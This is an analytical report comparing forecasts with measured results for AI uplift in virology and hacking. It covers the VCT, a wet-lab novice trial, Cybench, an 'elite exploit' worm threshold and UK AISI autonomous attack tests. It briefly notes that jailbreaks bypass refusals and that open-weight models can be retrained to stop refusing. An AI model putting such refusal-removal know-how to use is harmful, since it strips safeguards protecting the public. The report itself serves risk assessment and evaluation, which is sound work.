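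The median expert's forecast was 1.25% for a scenario in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise live influenza virus. Participants also forecast the same scenario with two safeguards. AI companies would keep their most capable models closed, so that outsiders couldn't download them, and would protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Major economies would require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. With both safeguards, the forecast fell to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase over the baseline.

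These numbers seem rough. The median risk forecast was a quarter of a percentage point lower for a scenario in which half of non-experts can make influenza virus than for one in which a model does well on a written test, although the first seems plainly more dangerous. So small a difference may mean nothing, but if participants had distinguished sharply between test results and what beginners can actually do, the forecast for the influenza scenario should have been much higher than the other.

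o3's result met the condition in the VCT forecast, but this is not evidence that the 1.5% attached to the condition was correct. The forecast is for 2028, and even 2028 will barely test it. A year without such an epidemic has a 98.5% chance under one forecast and a 99.7% chance under the other, so it will favour the lower figure by a ratio of only about 1.01 to 1. An epidemic would favour the higher figure by five to one. It would take about 133 quiet years in a row to favour the lower figure as strongly.

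It also matters why participants raised their forecasts. If one person's baseline was 0.3% and their forecast after a crossing was 1.5%, the two figures limit how likely they could have thought a crossing was. Let c be the probability they gave to a crossing by early 2026 and r the percentage risk they expected without one. Then

0.3 = 1.5c + r(1 − c)

Since r cannot be negative, c can be at most 0.2, though this holds only roughly for the experts as a group because the published figures are medians. Anyone with these beliefs would have been surprised by an early crossing and taken it as a sign that AI in general was advancing faster than expected and that more dangerous skills might be close. Some of the rise to 1.5% probably reflects that wider inference, so the extra 1.2 percentage points are not an estimate of the harm that a good virology troubleshooter would cause by itself.

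Participants could lower the figure again because of what they learned along with the news of the crossing. Someone who imagined that a model equal to the best virologists could tutor a beginner through a whole project might be less alarmed after learning that specialists average 22.1% on the test. Most forecasters did slightly lower their forecasts for 2028 after seeing the results of a laboratory trial with novices, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

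The forecast of 0.4% with safeguards calls for separate caution because it assumed that the most capable models would stay closed. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that six open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, scored between 50% and 56% on the 107 questions in the revised VCT that need no image. Virologists scored 21.1% on the same questions. These scores are not directly comparable with o3's 43.8% on the full test, but they show that models far ahead of the experts on text questions are available outside any company's control. A user can retrain such a model to stop refusing, and a company cannot prevent this by protecting its own service against jailbreaks. DNA screening would still work because it does not depend on which model a person used.

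### What a biology test can show about danger

The VCT has considerable influence on how developers judge their models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists it among the three most common public tests for biological risk. OpenAI uses it as one of four signs that a model could give a novice meaningful help towards a known severe threat, and compares each model's score with a baseline of 31%, which about four in five virologists fall short of. Whether a written test can support such judgments is disputed.

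The main objection is that harm requires physical work. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues that access to information is only one part of a chain, and that no harm can follow until someone has physically tested and released a biological agent. It also concludes that the language models then available did not meaningfully increase the risk over having the internet alone. That conclusion is out of date for current models, since it came before o3 and everything in the table above, but the argument about physical work does not depend on how good the models are.

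SecureBio answers that it designed the VCT around knowledge that usually comes from experience. The questions cover the points where virologists think a person without an expert to consult is most likely to fail. A critic could reply that only someone with training could ask such detailed questions. SecureBio partly accepts this, but argues that tutorials, manuals and models can bring a beginner to the point of getting stuck, and that a model can then help with the problem.

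This is a good answer to the claim that the test measures only book learning. It is less convincing about beginners, who have to describe the problem themselves, without a list of statements to choose from, and carry out the advice by hand. Reflection AI likewise does not treat its VCT results as evidence of successful laboratory work or of help to a user.

Hendrycks and Hiscott go further than SecureBio. They call VCT performance a reasonable proxy for useful virological ability, and argue that models which spread this ability from a few hundred people to hundreds of millions raise the risk by orders of magnitude. The experts in the forecasting study disagreed. Their median forecast rose only fivefold, which suggests that most of them thought other obstacles would stop nearly all the people who gained the knowledge. Hendrycks and Hiscott make a better argument about where to set the threshold.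 They argue that a real virologist has enough skill to do serious harm, so a rule that treats a model as dangerous only when it beats most virologists would miss models that are already dangerous. On this view, the forecasters' threshold, the performance of the best of five teams, was too high, and the capability that mattered may have arrived with the models of 2024.

Different troubleshooting tests also give different answers. OpenAI compared Astra with experts on the VCT and three others:

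| Test | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct | Expert level used for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

ProtocolQA covers errors that the test makers put into well-known published procedures, and Astra falls short of the expert level on it even if every refusal counts in its favour. Astra can do well without the list of answers that the VCT provides. It is ahead of the experts on TroubleshootingBench, which requires written answers, as ProtocolQA does, and covers procedures that are not available online. The expert groups were small, with 19 scientists for ProtocolQA and 12 for TroubleshootingBench, so chance may account for some of the difference. Even so, "expert-level troubleshooting"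 is too broad a description of the VCT result. Judging by Astra, a forecast of when a model would reach the expert level on the written ProtocolQA questions would still be unresolved.

Cai (2025) reports in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that his team at SecureBio validated AI-written protocols in real laboratories. This makes it more likely that the advice is sound, but a correct protocol can still be too difficult for a beginner. In *2025 in Review*, Mueller and Donoughe (2026), who lead SecureBio and its AI work, call it an open question how scores on such tests translate into changes in real-world risk.

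Even trained virologists were slow to use the models. After the test, SecureBio asked some participants whether a model that matched their performance would make them more productive, and almost all expected large gains. It then asked whether they used language models in their work, and all of them said no. Models at that level had been commercially available for a year. An attacker might be more motivated to try them, but would have less of the training needed to notice a bad answer.

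OpenAI treats Astra as highly capable in biology as a precaution, and allows that laboratory studies of uplift may change that conclusion.

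## The wet-lab trial of 2025, where forecasters expected too much of AI

In the summer of 2025 the nonprofit Active Site tested how much AI models help beginners with real laboratory work. One of the models was o3, which had matched a top team of virologists on the VCT that spring, years before most forecasters expected any model to do so. This time forecasters overestimated the models. The median forecaster expected 27% of the beginners with access to models to complete the main tasks, but only 5.2% did.

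### The trial and its main result

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes eight weeks of work by 153 people in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biology or a related subject, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the latest AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology requests.

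The three core tasks represented the main stages of reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. They received goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which procedure to follow and which materials to request. They could make as many attempts as they liked in 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

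Five of the 76 participants with only the internet completed all three tasks (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with models (5.2%). If models made no difference, the group with models would still have at least four of the nine successes 76% of the time, so this result is no evidence that models helped. The internet group's 1.4-point lead is no evidence that models hindered participants either, since one participant accounts for 1.3 points.

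The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues chose its size based on pilot work and expert advice, which suggested that far more people would succeed. They calculate that, because so few did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

| Task | Planners' assumption, internet only | Planners' assumption, with models | Result, internet only | Result, with models |
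|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing human cells | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The planners also misjudged where models would help. They assumed a large benefit for assembling DNA, which involves a lot of computer work, and a small one for growing cells, which people usually learn beside someone experienced. The largest gain was in growing cells, and there was none in assembling DNA.

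### How the same trial suggests an uplift of 1.4 times

After seeing the low success rates, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in the trial, including a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid and a later task in measuring RNA. They estimated that access to models made participants 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the chance that models helped at all at 85.5%.

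The two results differ partly because one counts only the nine people who completed the whole core sequence, while the other counts successes on five separate tasks, which the success rates imply totaled about 280. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. Its success rate ranged from about 0.85 times the internet group's for assembling DNA to about 1.6 times for measuring RNA.

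Completing the sequence also requires the same person to succeed at each task. In the group with models, 14 people produced the virus and 12 assembled the DNA, but only four did both. In the internet group, nine produced the virus, 14 assembled the DNA, and five did both. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants can swing a result based on so few successes.

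The combined analysis assumes that the effects on different tasks are related, so it uses results from each task to help estimate the effects on the others. This is why its estimated ratio for the core sequence is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35, although the observed ratio was 0.79. The assumption is reasonable, but Hong and colleagues chose the analysis after seeing the data, so the result is weaker evidence than one from a planned test.

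Other signs that the models helped need similar caution. For 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. But a person who reaches a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so the 21 results are not independent. The group with models also did better at growing cells, and the difference was statistically significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions (79.7% against 62.5%), but not among all participants. Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, which makes one significant result weaker evidence.

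The evidence against a large benefit is stronger than the evidence for a small one. For the core sequence, even the simple comparison of four successes with five gives a 95% interval with an upper end of 2.62. The interval for a typical task happens to have the same upper end.

### What forecasters had predicted

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what percentage of each group would complete all three core tasks. The median answers were:

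| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median biosecurity expert's forecasts fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

Although the trial was too small to detect modest help from models, it was large enough to contradict the median forecast. If the true success rate with models had been 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. At the 16% superforecasters predicted, it would have been about 0.4%. The median forecast for the internet group was much more consistent with the result. With a true rate of 12%, five or fewer successes among 76 people would happen about 9% of the time. These figures measure the error in the central forecasts, but forecasters also gave ranges,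 so the figures do not show how surprised each forecaster should have been.

After the trial, but before they knew who had been in which group, the organisers lowered the pass mark for producing the virus to a fifth of the original because participants had received too little material to reach the original mark. This change can only have raised the success rates, so it does not explain why the forecasts were too high.

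The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, but much of their error came from overestimating beginners rather than AI. They expected people with only the internet to succeed more than four times as often as those people actually did, perhaps because experts who find a procedure routine may have forgotten how hard it was to learn. Their two medians imply that models would raise the success rate by a third, which is almost the same as the ratio of 1.32 in the combined analysis. The superforecasters' medians imply that the rate would double.

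The statistical support for differences between the groups is weak. When the Forecasting Research Institute compared virologists with everyone else, the p-value was 0.065 for the forecasts with models and 0.179 for those without. When it compared superforecasters with both kinds of expert, the p-values were 0.239 and 0.727. None is below the usual 0.05 threshold. In more than 75% of the repeated random samples the institute drew from its respondents, superforecasters had the lowest medians, biosecurity experts the next lowest and virologists the highest. That order is more likely right than wrong, but it comes from one trial and only 17 virologists.

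People may overestimate the effects a trial will find, whatever its subject. Hong and colleagues cite evidence from 100 social science projects that forecasters on average expect larger effects than researchers measure. Some of the error in these forecasts may therefore have little to do with beliefs about AI. The trial's planners also expected too much, and their assumption of 40.4% with models was further from the result than the median forecast.

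### How the result changed forecasts of an outbreak

The forecasters also estimated the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, after learning the result of the trial, 65 of the 77 answered again, and their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The institute's summary says that most forecasters lowered their forecasts, but only 26 of the 65 (40%) did, while 30 left theirs unchanged and nine raised them.

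A small change is reasonable because the trial covers only one route to an outbreak, in which a novice uses a chatbot. An outbreak could also start with a laboratory accident or an attack by trained scientists. The forecasters made a larger cut to their estimates of how many novices could complete a full virus reconstruction.

The forecasters had also estimated the risk of an outbreak if a repeat of the trial gave more worrying results. Their median forecast was 0.7% if 25% of people with models succeeded and only 5% of people without them did, and 1.3% if half of the participants succeeded. The median expert in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* had given a similar figure, 1.5%, for a model that merely matched a top team on the VCT, though the panels and exact questions differed. The earlier panel may have assumed that a model with such a score would help more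 in practice than o3 did.

The outbreak forecasts were also much closer together in the second survey than in the first, when the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%. But the forecasters had by then seen one another's answers as well as the result, so some may simply have moved towards the group, which would not necessarily make their forecasts more accurate.

The forecasters who best predicted the trial gave only slightly lower estimates of the danger than the others did. The institute identified the 15 people who had been most accurate on 12 measurable results of the trial, ten of them superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak was 0.18% before they learned the result and 0.10% afterwards.

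### Biology tasks without a laboratory

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), also published in February 2026, found that models helped novices a great deal with biology tasks on a computer. It used eight sets of tasks, including the VCT. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high for participants with models as for those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, or roughly three and a half times, and this is the figure to compare with the laboratory trial's 1.42.

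Better models cannot explain the difference, since both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, while virologists scored 22.2%. Novices can therefore use a model to answer expert questions they could not answer alone. But o3 alone scored 43.8%, so the novices probably rejected some correct answers or failed to get them from the models.

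On the VCT, participants could succeed by copying the model's choices, but in the laboratory they had to carry out the advice by hand. They also had 156 hours for all the laboratory work, while the longest computer tasks allowed up to 13 hours. With more time, people with only the internet might eventually find much of what a model would have given them at once. Two results fit this explanation. In the laboratory, the group with models succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier on average. In the computer study, models gave no advantage on a long virology task for which everyone received the key scientific paper, with novices scoring 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having the paper removed the need to search for information, though they had also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task.

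The computer study has weaknesses that its narrow interval does not reflect. Only ten people, all from non-scientific backgrounds, did the written tasks, alternating between working with and without models. They answered many questions, but a different ten might have used models more or less skilfully. Another 47 people with technical backgrounds did the coding tasks, usually one each. Some participants already had experience testing models and writing prompts, whereas everyone in the laboratory trial got four hours of training. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two studies, calls both of them randomised trials, but Zhang and colleagues assigned conditions at random only for the coding tasks.

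Despite these weaknesses, the VCT gain from 5.1% to 27.7% is too large to dismiss. Together, the studies suggest that forecasters would have done better to predict uplift separately for written problems and physical work. Zhang and colleagues say it is still unclear how far their results apply in a laboratory.

### Whether newer models would help more

The laboratory result may be explained by beginners' lack of practical skill, which is hard to teach through text. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model. Hong and colleagues also found that, during the trial, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

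Wrong advice was another problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and Sanders, November 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with models. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 77 people with models as requesting the right materials for assembling DNA, but many of the 56 had also requested extra materials and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempts, only 29 people had a combination of materials and method that could have worked. Twelve people completed the task, which is 41% of those 29 but only 21% of the 56. The lower figure had made handling the materials seem to be the main obstacle.

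The 41% may overestimate what everyone could have done, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the lab. The internet group had to make the same choices without models and did about as well at the task. Still, the analysis weakens the claim that practical skill alone kept uplift low. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with poorly written questions, so they think a new trial could find more uplift.

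The median forecast was that 27% of the group with models would complete all three tasks. Only 18% produced the virus, one of those tasks, so the forecast would have been too high even if everyone had assembled the DNA perfectly. For 27% to succeed, models would have had to help more people produce the virus as well as assemble DNA.

After learning the result, forecasters expected only slow improvement. Their median prediction for the group with models was 7% if researchers repeated the trial in 2026 and 11% if they did so in 2030. The middle half of answers ran from 6% to 7.5% for 2026 and from 8% to 15% for 2030. The forecasters made these predictions before Rodriguez and colleagues published their analysis, and 7% may be too low if wrong advice mattered as much as that analysis suggests. The earlier forecasts of test scores are another reason to doubt that progress will be so slow, but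 the trial showed that a model's high test scores may do little to help a beginner in the lab.

No team appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, though Active Site intends to run one. One of the trial's senior authors recommends a large trial about every six months, in lessons published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers released new models while it was running.

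A repeat of the trial could also find more uplift because people have become better at using models. METR notes that 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image, though photographs might help a model identify what went wrong. It adds that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate how much models would help someone outside a study. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made success easier than in reality, but they had only eight weeks and could not work on the tasks at home.

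A second trial of the same size would test the new forecasts only roughly. With 77 people in the group with AI models, the difference between 6% and 7.5% is about one person. If the true success rate were 7%, at least nine people, about 12% of the group, would still succeed in roughly one trial out of eleven.

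## Cyber attack capabilities, forecast in 2025 and measured in 2026

Forecasters mostly underestimated AI's hacking ability, as they did its performance on the virology test. By the end of 2025, the best score on a standard hacking test was 20 points above the median forecast. In spring 2026, two models exceeded a trend that British government researchers had estimated just that February. The forecast most closely tied to serious harm is about when AI will let thousands of ordinary hackers write very powerful exploits, or code that takes advantage of software flaws. The median superforecaster expects this in 2029 and the median expert in 2031, but no one appears to have run the study needed to determine whether it has happened.

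### Scores on a hacking test

From 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, the website AI Digest ran an online survey about AI progress, which drew 421 respondents (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). Most had worked on or studied AI, usually for five years or less, and had found the survey through social media or a newsletter. A few had strong forecasting records, but AI Digest did not select respondents for accuracy or knowledge of computer security.

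One question was about Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional competitions in which teams race to find weaknesses in computer programs. The best score was 35% when respondents made their forecasts. Their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 62%, but the actual result was 82%, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. Their median forecasts for four other tests, of coding, machine-learning research, computer use and mathematics, were all closer to the actual results.

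Epoch AI read a few dozen respondents' explanations and found two likely reasons for the miss. Some respondents called the test hard and did not extend the existing trend in scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because of the scrutiny that would follow. The second group was partly forecasting what companies would publish, so their low forecasts don't necessarily mean they misjudged the models.

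Staff of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, did particularly well on Cybench compared with other respondents. But the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* shows that each of the three employees it names did worst on a test where he had overestimated progress. Their success on Cybench may reflect a general expectation of fast progress more than special insight into hacking.

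In April 2025 the same group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances extremely quickly. One of the survey's organisers wrote its security supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which predicted that the best model inside the leading US company would score 80% on Cybench by December 2025 and 100% by December 2026. The first figure is very close to the published 82%, although Dean's rules were different. They made a high score easier to reach by allowing ten attempts at each task and counting unreleased models, but they also required the model to cost no more than a human doing the same work.

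Dean got his figure by extending past scores along an S-shaped curve, roughly the step some of the survey's respondents had skipped. He also published his forecast more than two months after the survey closed. His forecast of 100% does not resolve until the end of 2026.

### Elite Exploit Uplift

Cybench and VCT scores measure what a model can do alone. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) instead defined a threshold by what people could do with a model's help. Halstead and Righetti, both at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey experts and superforecasters about the threshold.

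A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to another. Halstead and Righetti study worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on many machines. They estimate that in 2017 WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. State hackers launched both within two months of a leak of exploits developed by the US National Security Agency. Before 2005, individuals with modest skills often released worms that spread very widely, but security has since improved so much that they can no longer do this. Halstead and Righetti conclude that getting an exploit is now the main obstacle, because the other work needed to make such a worm is much easier.

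They call an exploit "elite" if it needs no action by the victim, lets an attacker run code remotely on the victim's machine, gives administrator-level control or higher, and works on more than 10 million systems.

Elite Exploit Uplift would be a study finding that access to frontier AI models enables 25% of moderately skilled professional hackers, each working alone, to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time effort. Survey respondents roughly estimated that there were 10,000 to 100,000 such hackers in the world, so a quarter would be 2,500 to 25,000 people. They also estimated that only about 15 to 55 states have leading cyber capabilities.

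Thirteen superforecasters and eight cyber security experts answered the survey in July and August 2025. A second round, in December 2025 and January 2026, drew thirteen superforecasters and only four experts. The experts were people whom Halstead and Righetti could easily reach, and some had also commented on drafts of the report. Respondents were paid about $700 each on average, with no reward for accuracy, and had no chance to discuss their answers. All received a 16-page early version of the report, without its probability estimates, so they probably shared its view of the problem.

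Halstead and Righetti's summary gives 2031 as the median expert's date for Elite Exploit Uplift and 2029 as the median superforecaster's. Later, the report gives the first-round medians of 2032 and 2030. This one-year difference is small compared with the uncertainty in a panel of this size. With eight experts, the median falls between the fourth and fifth answers, so one changed answer could move it by a year.

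In both pairs of dates, superforecasters expected the threshold to be crossed two years sooner than experts did. In the XPT, experts had expected faster AI progress than superforecasters had. The groups are too small to show whether the order has really reversed. The dates were also published without probabilities, so they don't show how likely respondents thought an early crossing was.

When respondents gave these dates, AI models were good at finding flaws in software but poor at turning them into working exploits. This was still true in early 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, did so 181 times with the same flaws.

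Halstead and Righetti write that the forecast dates "now appear conservative". They think it is difficult to rule out that a model as capable as Mythos would meet the threshold if the model had no safeguards and anyone could download it, but they do not claim that any model has met it. The forecasts are still open, so a superforecaster who said 2029 could still be right.

### The untested parts of the definition

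The biggest gap is that Halstead and Righetti cite no trial in which moderately skilled hackers worked with a frontier model for three months. The Mythos results came from expert teams with very large computing budgets, and Anthropic reported them without independent verification.

The wet-lab trial suggests that a capable model does not necessarily make its users capable, but lab work is an imperfect comparison for hacking. A beginner in a laboratory has to do the physical work, while a model can write and test code itself. If the model can do this with little direction, the hacker's own skill may hardly matter. However, novices using models did much worse on the VCT than o3 did alone.

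Halstead and Righetti also found no single exploit that met all four conditions. The closest met three but affected an operating system that runs on only a small fraction of servers, so it fell far short of 10 million systems. This may be because widely used software is better defended, or only because of which programs Anthropic chose to examine.

They give limited access as their reason for thinking that no model has met the threshold. Anthropic at first offered Mythos to roughly 150 vetted organisations for defensive work, and no version without strong safeguards was public when they wrote. The survey's damage estimates did assume a model that anyone could download. But the definition of Elite Exploit Uplift mentions only a study's finding, and a study could use a restricted model. Researchers could therefore report that a model had met the threshold well before the danger that the survey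 describes, and the right date depends on whether respondents were forecasting the study's finding or the danger.

A proper study would be expensive, since forty hackers working full time for three months would put in a total of ten years of work. If ten succeeded, the 95% interval for the true success rate would run from about 14% to 40%, too wide to show whether the rate was above 25%. Researchers would also need a group without AI to find out how many hackers could have succeeded anyway. If nobody pays for such a study, models could be good enough to cross the threshold for years before anyone records it.

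### The UK government's measurements

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tests models working without human help. In one test, the model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated small company network. The model starts with access to the network, which nobody defends.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the attack, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The newer Mythos also completed a second simulated attack, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

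With so few attempts, the rise from three successes to six is weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions of Mythos were equally good and had nine successes between them, the newer one would get at least six about 18% of the time. The newer version's success on the second simulation is better evidence.

The length of the attack helps to explain why results like these can arrive suddenly. Suppose that a model has the same independent chance of completing each step and gets only one try. With a 90% chance per step, it would finish the whole attack only

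0.9³² ≈ 3%

of the time. At 96.3% per step it would finish 30% of the time, and at 98.4% it would finish 60% of the time. Real models can try again, and some steps are harder than others, but small gains in reliability probably still make a large difference to the final result. A forecaster who looks only at completed attacks would see almost nothing until shortly before models began to finish them regularly.

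AISI also uses a separate set of shorter tasks to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. Researchers timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. In AISI's example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes.

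In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, the slower rate multiplies the horizon by

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

and the faster one by

2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. AISI is unsure whether they are part of a new, faster trend or an isolated jump.

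The tasks are too short to show how large the jump was. Only six take an expert about eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five every time. These results appeared about eight months after Sonnet 4.5. In that time, a 16-minute horizon that doubled every 4.7 months would reach only about 50 minutes. AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task, because without the limit the success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

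These revisions matter because extrapolating trends is the main alternative to asking people for their judgement. Extending AISI's November trend would have predicted less than half as much growth in the horizon over a year as the February estimate did, and even the February estimate soon proved too slow. AISI had tested that estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate therefore did not depend on any single model, but later models could still depart from the trend. AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction.

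AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's tests of software work, close to its own figure of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. The Decoder reports that AISI sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If so, forecasters who underestimate progress in coding will probably underestimate progress in hacking too.

AISI's results do not show whether a model has reached Elite Exploit Uplift. The simulated attacks start with the attacker already inside the network, so they test skills that Halstead and Righetti deliberately left out of their definition. The shorter tasks include finding and exploiting weaknesses, but only in self-contained exercises, and success in those is weak evidence that a model could do the same to software on 10 million machines.

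### The hacking horizon in AI 2027

Dean had also forecast what he called a hacking horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time at no greater cost than a top five-person team. Task length is the time that team would need. His figures for the leading US company were 10 minutes in December 2024, 50 minutes in December 2025 and 5 hours in December 2026.

No one appears to have measured this quantity. AISI's horizon is not a substitute because it requires 80% success and uses the time that one expert would take. The growth rates are easier to compare. Dean forecast that his horizon would grow fivefold in 2025 and sixfold in 2026, doubling about every 5.2 months and then every 4.6 months. His figures, published in April 2025, are much closer to AISI's February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months than AISI's own November estimate was. His pace for 2026 may turn out to be too slow.

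This does little to support his figures for 2027. He forecasts that the horizon will reach 200,000 hours by December 2027, 40,000 times his figure for a year earlier. At AISI's February pace, it would grow about sixfold over the same year. The difference comes mainly from an assumption that AI will by then be speeding up AI research a thousandfold, which cannot be tested with results from 2025 and early 2026.

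The supplement also includes polls of people at AI security workshops. In November 2024, 21 of 27 respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal a leading US company's AI model before 2030. This forecast will be hard to check because a successful theft might never become public.

### OpenAI's risk levels

Other forecasts concerned the danger levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. When AI Digest ran its survey, OpenAI used four levels, from Low to Critical, and rated its models Low for cyber security. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the rating would rise to Medium during 2025. It did, so the forecast's Brier score was 0.16, somewhat better than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored.

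In February 2026 OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyber security, the first model it had treated this way at launch, and on 1 September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level. Neither AI Digest's survey nor the worm survey asked when this would happen, so their forecasts cannot be scored against the seven months between the two designations. OpenAI had also revised its framework in 2025, so the levels may not mean exactly what they meant to the survey's respondents.

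A designation also differs from a test score because a company can raise it either when a model improves or when the company becomes less willing to accept uncertainty. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High as a precaution, which did not require showing that the model had reached that level. The Critical designation is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it does not show that a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could produce elite exploits with Astra's help.

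### From capability to damage

Respondents to the worm survey also estimated how much harm would follow if a study found Elite Exploit Uplift at the end of 2025 and anyone could download the models. The median expert gave a 41% chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026, and the median superforecaster gave 15%. These figures are about 3.5 and 3 times their estimates without the uplift, which were therefore about 12% and 5%.

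These forecasts cannot be checked against outcomes, because the higher ones depend on a study that did not happen and the lower ones assume that AI would stop improving. They can only be compared roughly with the historical rate. Of the data-damaging worms since 2009, only NotPetya caused about $10 billion of damage, which suggests a yearly chance of about 6% for an attack that damaging. The superforecasters' 5% is close to that, and the experts' 12% is about double.

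Respondents' estimates of total damage are harder to believe. Even without the uplift, the median expert expected $15 billion of damage in 2026 and the median superforecaster $10 billion. Halstead and Righetti call these figures implausible because they are about ten times the historical average. The estimates may be so high partly because both medians included about a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, which alone adds $1 billion to $10 billion to the expected total. People find it hard to distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%, and that difference could change the total by billions of dollars.

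Respondents expected more damage because individual hackers are numerous and less restrained than states, and because a badly aimed worm can do enormous harm. The main reason for doubt is that defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. Halstead and Righetti think the risk would probably rise for the first weeks or months after a release, since users take time to install patches. They are unsure about the longer run because developers could use AI to remove flaws before selling software.

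RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) was a question about actual harm that ran from 19 December 2025 to 1 July 2026. Sixty-seven people forecast whether such an attack would disrupt critical infrastructure, such as power, water or hospitals, in any of the 19 countries that belong to the G20. The crowd's final forecast was 4%, and the question resolved as "did not happen".

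That forecast's Brier score is 0.0016, which is excellent but not very informative. The 4% is the crowd's last forecast before the question closed, when almost the whole period had passed and a low number was much easier to justify than in December. The outcome is also weak evidence about the true risk, since it was only 1.2 times as likely under a 4% risk as under a 20% risk.

An attack that caused a two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million could have counted. But credible reports had to describe the attack as making substantial use of AI, and a government, a major technology or security company, or a similar body had to link it to a state. If investigators had failed to identify the attacker in time, the question would still have resolved as "did not happen".

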